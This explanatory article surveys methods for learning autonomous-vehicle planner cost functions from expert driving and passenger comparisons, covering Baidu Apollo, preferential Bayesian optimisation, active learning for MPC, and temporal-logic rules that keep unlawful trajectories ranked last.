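Fan and colleagues replaced hand-tuning with recorded driving in Baidu's Apollo system. For each recorded scene, the software generates random trajectories that the car could have driven from the same starting point. It then adjusts the cost so that the expert's trajectory ranks above them. If $y$ is the amount by which the expert's trajectory costs more than a random one, the loss to be minimised is

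$$L(y) = \begin{cases} y & \text{if } y \ge 0,\\ 0.05\,y & \text{if } y < 0.\end{cases}$$

The loss is large when the expert's trajectory scores worse than the alternative. Once it scores better, increasing the margin reduces the loss only slightly.

These pairs resemble comparison queries, but no passenger answered them. The software assumes that the expert's driving is, on average, among the best possible trajectories. It therefore learns what expert drivers do, which may differ from what passengers want, as the study of disguised driving styles found. Random trajectories are often obviously bad, so many pairs probably provide little information about subtle differences in comfort.

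Comparing trajectories only within a scene matters because feature values differ greatly between heavy traffic and an open motorway. Pooling trajectories from both can bias the learned weights, even if the same weights would be right in both settings.

The researchers applied the method to the part of the planner that chooses the car's speed along a given path. A small neural network with 21 inputs and one layer of 15 units scores the features at each moment, and the cost is a weighted sum of the scores at 18 points in time. The cost is therefore not a plain weighted sum of the features. The training data came from more than 1,000 hours of expert driving and included 2.8 billion random trajectories.

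In more than 3,400 simulated scenarios, the tuned planner caused no collisions and always kept to the speed limit. Forward acceleration stayed within the set limit 99.3% of the time, compared with 86.8% for a method that learned to distinguish human trajectories from random ones without comparing them scene by scene. By 25 July 2018, cars using the tuned cost function had driven more than 25,000 miles on roads. Fan and colleagues say it performed well there, but they report no measurements from the road and do not compare it with the hand-tuned cost function it was meant to replace.

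### Learning a passenger's five weights

Theiner and colleagues want the passenger to set the five comfort weights by comparing rides. Their method, preferential Bayesian optimisation, uses a Gaussian process to predict how much the passenger would like a ride from the planner's weights, rather than from the features of a trajectory as the mini-golf robot did. The software picks two sets of weights, the car drives with each, and the passenger says which ride was better. The model then updates its estimate of how much the passenger would like all the other settings.

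The passenger has to sit through both rides, so the software chooses the pair with the highest expected value of

$$\max\{G(\theta_a), G(\theta_b)\},$$

where $G$ is the passenger's unknown utility for a set of weights $\theta$. This favours pairs in which at least one ride is likely to be good. Even so, the researchers found that tuning more than three weights in this way took an impractical number of rides, and that early rides could be very uncomfortable.

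They therefore used human driving data to give the software a starting point. Several advanced drivers, told to drive either comfortably or quickly, drove 22 laps of a 2.4 km test track, and the researchers identified five driving styles in the recordings. They used four of these styles to build a statistical model of how people drive each part of the track. A "virtual decision maker" then prefers whichever planned lap is more probable under that model.

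Trying five values for each of the five weights gives 3,125 settings and nearly 4.9 million pairs of settings. The software starts with the virtual decision maker's answers to the 243 pairs where its preference is strongest. It assumes these answers are much noisier than the passenger's, so the passenger can overrule them.

A simulated passenger, based on the fifth driving style, then answered the questions. In one run, the standard method needed about 60 questions to find weights as good as those the informed method had after one. Sixty questions require 120 laps, or 288 km of driving. Over ten runs, five with each method, the informed method consistently did better. It also mostly avoided excessive speeds, needlessly slow cornering, and heavy braking or acceleration mid-bend.

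This is a large saving, but the test suited the method. The simulated passenger judged laps by the same kind of formula as the virtual decision maker, on the same track, and always answered consistently. The more a ride resembled somebody's recorded driving, the higher the passenger rated it. A real passenger might want something none of the drivers demonstrated, and the head start could then add questions before it saved any.

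### Choosing questions for predictive controllers

In *Active Learning MPC Objective Functions from Preferences*, El Hasnaouy, Krupa and colleagues (2026) also try to reduce the number of comparisons needed to learn the cost function of a model predictive controller (MPC). They fit the cost function with the logistic choice formula. In their earlier work, they needed hundreds of comparisons to outperform the controllers that had produced the examples.

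Their first strategy picks questions from an existing pool. It scores each pair by how close the predicted choice is to 50/50, multiplied by a measure of variety. Closeness to 50/50 alone would favour pairs of identical trajectories, the same flaw that volume removal showed with the home robot arm. They therefore measure variety as the pair's distance from earlier questions plus the distance between its two options. Their second strategy creates new questions by running the current controller against one picked at random from a growing collection of earlier controllers.

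They tested both on a simulated system of three objects connected by springs, where the controller pushes the outer two objects to bring all three to rest. The test involved no vehicles or people. A programmed rule preferred whichever trajectory settled sooner or, if both took equally long, the one with the smaller maximum force.

After 40 answers, 20 of them about pairs the strategies had chosen, both controllers did better than one trained on randomly chosen pairs. They also did about as well as one trained on 300 answers. The rule ranked the pool-based controller above the 300-answer controller in 101 of 200 starting positions, and the other strategy's controller above it in 98.

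The count of 40 leaves out the choice between trained controllers, however. After each new answer, the researchers trained the controller twice from different starting points and kept the version that settled faster in test runs. They acknowledge that a real user would have to make that choice too, which means answering more questions. The programmed rule was also perfectly consistent, unlike a passenger who has just sat through several similar rides.

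### Rules that no answer can outvote

A passenger may prefer a ride that breaks the law, such as one that rolls slowly through a stop sign. In *A Safe Preference Learning Approach for Personalization with Applications to Autonomous Vehicles*, Karagulle, Aréchiga and colleagues (2023) designed a utility that never ranks such a ride above a lawful one, however the passenger answers the preference questions. They write the traffic rules in signal temporal logic, a formal language for statements about how quantities change over time, such as "the speed always stays below the limit".

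Each rule gives a trajectory a score called robustness, which is positive if the trajectory follows the rule and negative if it breaks it. The size of the score shows by how much. When two requirements must both hold, the score is the smaller of the two, and when a requirement must always hold, it is the lowest score at any moment. Karagulle and colleagues multiply the parts of the rule by positive weights. With margins $m_1$ and $m_2$ on two requirements, the weighted score is

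$$r = \min(w_1 m_1,\; w_2 m_2).$$

Suppose a car passing a pedestrian must drive at 30 km/h or less and stay at least 2 metres away. The table compares the weighted score with an ordinary weighted sum of the same margins.

| Trajectory | Speed margin | Gap margin | Weighted sum, weights (1, 1) | Rule score, weights (1, 1) | Rule score, weights (0.2, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 km/h, 3 m away | 5 | 1 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
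| 28 km/h, 5 m away | 2 | 3 | 5 | 2 | 0.4 |
| 20 km/h, 1.5 m away | 10 | −0.5 | 9.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

The weighted sum gives the highest rank to the trajectory that passes too close, because its low speed makes up for the small gap. The rule score is the minimum of the weighted margins, and it always ranks that trajectory last. The trajectory has a negative margin, which a positive weight cannot make positive, so the minimum is negative too. Changing the weights reverses the order of the two lawful trajectories, so the software can learn which one a passenger prefers.

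The software looks for weights that rank the preferred trajectory first in as many of the passenger's comparisons as possible. Multiplying the outermost weights by the same positive number doesn't change any ranking, so the software only needs to search weights up to 1. If a passenger prefers a rolling stop to a full one, no weights can reproduce that answer, and the software fits as many of the others as it can. Unlike the noisy-rational model, which assigns a probability to errors, this approach only counts how many answers the weights reproduce.

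Some rules, such as the one for stop signs, need special handling. The margin for "the speed is exactly zero" is never above zero, so taking the minimum of the margins would hide every other part of the rule. The researchers replace this margin with a true-or-false signal. If the car has not stopped, the score is infinitely negative; otherwise, the other parts determine it.

An earlier draft, *A Preference Learning Approach to Develop Safe and Personalizable Autonomous Vehicles*, reports detailed results for four participants in each of two simulated scenes, a stop sign and a pedestrian crossing. Each person compared 50 pairs of lawful trajectories. The researchers trained on 35 pairs and tested on the other 15, repeating this for ten random splits. The simplest version of their method tries 1,000 random sets of weights and keeps the best. They compared their method with a Bradley–Terry model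 with a linear utility and a support vector machine, a standard method for sorting examples into two classes.

| Measure | Weighted rules | Bradley–Terry | Support vector machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions, stop sign | 71% | 58% | 66% |
| Correct predictions, pedestrian crossing | 81% | 78% | 80% |
| Lawful trajectory preferred, after training on lawful pairs only | 100% | 17% | 15% |
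| Lawful trajectory preferred, after adding 50 pairs with a violation | 100% | 94% | 98% |

The last two rows come from the stop-sign scene. When the training data contained no violations, the two alternatives chose the unlawful trajectory most of the time, which is much worse than guessing. The features here were Fourier transforms, which describe a trajectory by its frequencies, so this is not a general failing of linear utilities. A linear utility with a hand-written feature for stopping, and a fixed large weight on it, might have done much better, but someone would have to choose that weight, which isn't necessary with the rule score.

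The published study had eight participants and reached the same general conclusion, that the method predicts preferences about as well as the alternatives and is much safer. People found even 50 questions a lot to answer, and in the draft all the methods predicted less well for participants who answered inconsistently. *Safe and Optimal Learning from Preferences via Weighted Temporal Logic* (2025) applies the approach to robotics and Formula 1.

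The guarantee covers only the rules that someone has written down, and it concerns how trajectories rank, not which ones are available to the car. If a child runs into the road, every available trajectory may break a rule. A planner with hard constraints then has no solution, while the weighted score can still rank the violations. But its weights would have come from a passenger's opinions about lawful driving, and nothing in the method makes them suitable for choosing between violations.

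### What has reached the road

Carmakers have supported some of this research. Volkswagen provided resources and expertise for Theiner and colleagues' study, and the Toyota Research Institute funded and took part in Karagulle and colleagues' work. Both studies were done only in simulation. Baidu's is the planner that has been driven on real roads, and its cost function came from expert drivers.

Some industrial research now uses human feedback to train a neural planner directly. *TrajHF*, published in 2025 by the Chinese carmaker Li Auto, uses reinforcement learning from human feedback to adjust a neural network that generates trajectories. The feedback changes the network's parameters, so there is no short list of weights for an engineer to inspect or a passenger to adjust. One company's research paper does not show that the industry has given up weighted costs, or that the cars Li Auto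 sells drive with a network trained this way.

There is no public evidence that any production car sets its planner's weights from its own passengers' comparisons. Manufacturers publish little about how they tune their planners, so some may privately use comparisons, for example from test drivers.
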